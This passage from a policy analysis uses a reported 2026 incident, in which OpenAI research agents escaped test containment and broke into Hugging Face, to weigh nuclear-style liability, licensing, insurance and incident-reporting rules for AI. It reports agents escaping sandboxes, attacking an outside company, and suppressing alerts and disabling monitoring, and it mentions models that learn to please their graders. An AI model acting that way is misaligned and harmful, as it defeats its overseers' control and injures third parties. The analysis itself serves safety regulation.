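OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) points to difficult tasks that gave the agents no safe way to give up, and to reduced safeguards on the company's internal tests. OpenAI's later update, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, traced most of the activity to a highly capable research model that the company had never released, and called the break-in the most severe activity of its kind that it had identified from its models. Forlini (2026) noted in Fortune that OpenAI had still not disclosed some details when it published its findings in August.

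California's account is much harsher. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards during testing and, in the weeks before the attack, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, and that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. No court has ruled on these claims. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singled the company out for a challenge every major AI lab had identified.

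If every lab has the same problem, that supports a general rule, but it would be a weak defence in an ordinary negligence case. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a court held a tugboat's owner at fault for not carrying a working radio, even though most tugboats had none, because a radio cost so little compared with the cargo. California has avoided having to prove negligence by suing for public nuisance and unfair business practices.

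Under the Price-Anderson Act, ordinary insurance pays for any nuclear accident that harms the public, however small, so a similar AI policy would probably have covered Hugging Face's losses from the break-in. The special rules for severe accidents might not have applied, because the NRC's tests require both a large release and serious damage off the site. Agents clearly got out of OpenAI's systems, but the damage might have been too small. The thresholds of $1 billion or 100 deaths in recent liability bills would probably have excluded the break-in too. Trout's "critical AI occurrence" also includes events that could easily have been catastrophic. Whether this was one depends on what the same agents might have done on a hospital's or power company's network, which lawyers could dispute for years.

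**Who would be liable?** OpenAI built the model, chose the test and ran the computers, so liability would be simple to assign even without a rule that directs all of it to the developer. Nuclear-style channelling would matter more if, for example, a supplier's faulty software had let the agents out, because OpenAI's policy would pay the supplier's share. California says the agents also compromised OpenAI's internal systems, but the policy would not cover that damage.

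Proving the cause might be easier than in a nuclear case. The investigators of this attack could study the agents' messages and reasoning, and gave a detailed account of it within weeks. The neighbours of Three Mile Island spent more than 20 years trying to prove what had caused their illnesses. Tran, however, argues that liability law assumes stable technologies and traceable causes, and that AI has neither. That is a serious problem when a model's advice passes through several companies before it hurts someone.

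A licence for released models would not have covered the research model, because OpenAI had not released it. The federal framework has the same gap, because it gives the government access only shortly before release. Nuclear law is stricter, since a company needs approval to start a reactor even if it never plans to sell electricity. The AI equivalent would be a licence to train and test models above a certain level of capability. Kierans and colleagues support checks of this kind from the start of development, because companies may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods without regulators noticing.

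### What the breach would have cost OpenAI

Suppose a licensing and insurance scheme had covered testing, with insurers and a state backstop paying victims first. The scheme could then have punished a safety breach by suspending the developer's licence, raising its premium or making it repay the compensation.

The table uses an invented developer that earns $100 million a day, half of it from its newest models. A suspension takes those models off the market for 19 days, as long as Anthropic's withdrawal in June. The developer pays $150 million a year for $2 billion of insurance, which is within the range Trout's insurers suggested. After a breach, the insurer raises the price by half.

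| Consequence of the breach | Break-in that costs others $50 million | Break-in that costs others $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Licence suspended for 19 days | $950 million | $950 million |
| Premium raised by half | $75 million a year | $75 million a year |
| Compensation repaid in full | $50 million | $20 billion |

Suspension is by far the largest penalty for the smaller break-in, although the developer would lose less if customers switched to its older models. For the larger break-in, repayment costs 21 times as much as suspension. Repayment alone would therefore cost a developer little after a near-miss, and suspension alone would cost it no more after a disaster than after a near-miss.

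If the scheme had covered only released models, OpenAI would have kept its licence and owed no repayment. An insurer could still have raised its premium at the next renewal, since a company that loses control of its tests is probably a worse risk in other ways too. If a scheme had covered testing on Price-Anderson's terms, OpenAI would have kept its liability cap despite the breach.

California's suit seeks two of these penalties together, asking the court to make OpenAI change its practices and surrender any profits from the risky ones. Those profits may be hard to calculate, because an unreleased research model earns nothing directly. The court could instead consider what OpenAI saved by testing with fewer safeguards, but that might be small compared with the danger.

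### Coarser checks

An outsider may be able to reduce the risk without knowing what a model will do. Shavell observed that inspectors can check equipment more cheaply than behaviour. At an AI developer, they can check whether a test environment can reach the internet, who receives the alarms and whether someone can switch the system off at any hour.

**Security controls.** An insurer or regulator could require developers to isolate dangerous tests and hire outsiders to try to break through the barriers. Checking that the barriers exist would not be enough, because OpenAI's agents escaped from an environment designed to contain them. The models must also be unable to tamper with the monitoring. According to Boone, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

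**Incident reporting.** Trout and colleagues would require companies to disclose severe AI incidents, as US securities rules do for cyberattacks, and would add a voluntary, anonymous database for other incidents. If OpenAI's more than 80 losses of control were reportable, a regulator might have seen the pattern before July, although some may have happened later. But a developer will hesitate to report a problem that raises its premium. Suppose a report adds $10 million to the bill, and an incident that the developer hides has a 10% chance of coming to light. The penalty for hiding it must then exceed

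$10 million ÷ 0.10 = $100 million

or silence is cheaper. Insurers could also promise not to raise the price for incidents that a developer reports promptly and fixes.

A reactor's licence lists the faults that require a shutdown, so nobody has to prove during an emergency that a meltdown is likely. An AI rule could require a developer to halt a test whenever monitoring fails or an agent contacts an outside system without permission. The rule would work only if someone noticed the problem. If California is right that Hugging Face had to tell OpenAI about the attack, a legal duty to stop would have made no difference until then. The government would also need a power designed for stopping tests, because its order to Anthropic relied on export controls and concerned models already on the market.

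A developer could pay a fee based on how much computing it uses for training and testing, which is easier to measure than danger. On its own, this fee would have the same weakness as the 1957 nuclear fee, which an owner could not reduce by being careful. A discount for verified precautions would help. If a developer spends $10 billion a year on computing and the fee is 1%, it owes $100 million. A 30% discount for passing an outside break-in test and meeting the reporting rules would save it $30 million a year, enough to pay for a $20 million improvement in containment. The discount would reward only listed precautions, so someone would have to keep the list up to date.

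These checks work better while a model is being tested than after its release. In a laboratory, good barriers can limit the harm even from a model that has learned to please its graders. Once a model has millions of users, or anyone can download it, there is no barrier left to inspect, and the evidence for its safety again comes mostly from tests of its behaviour.
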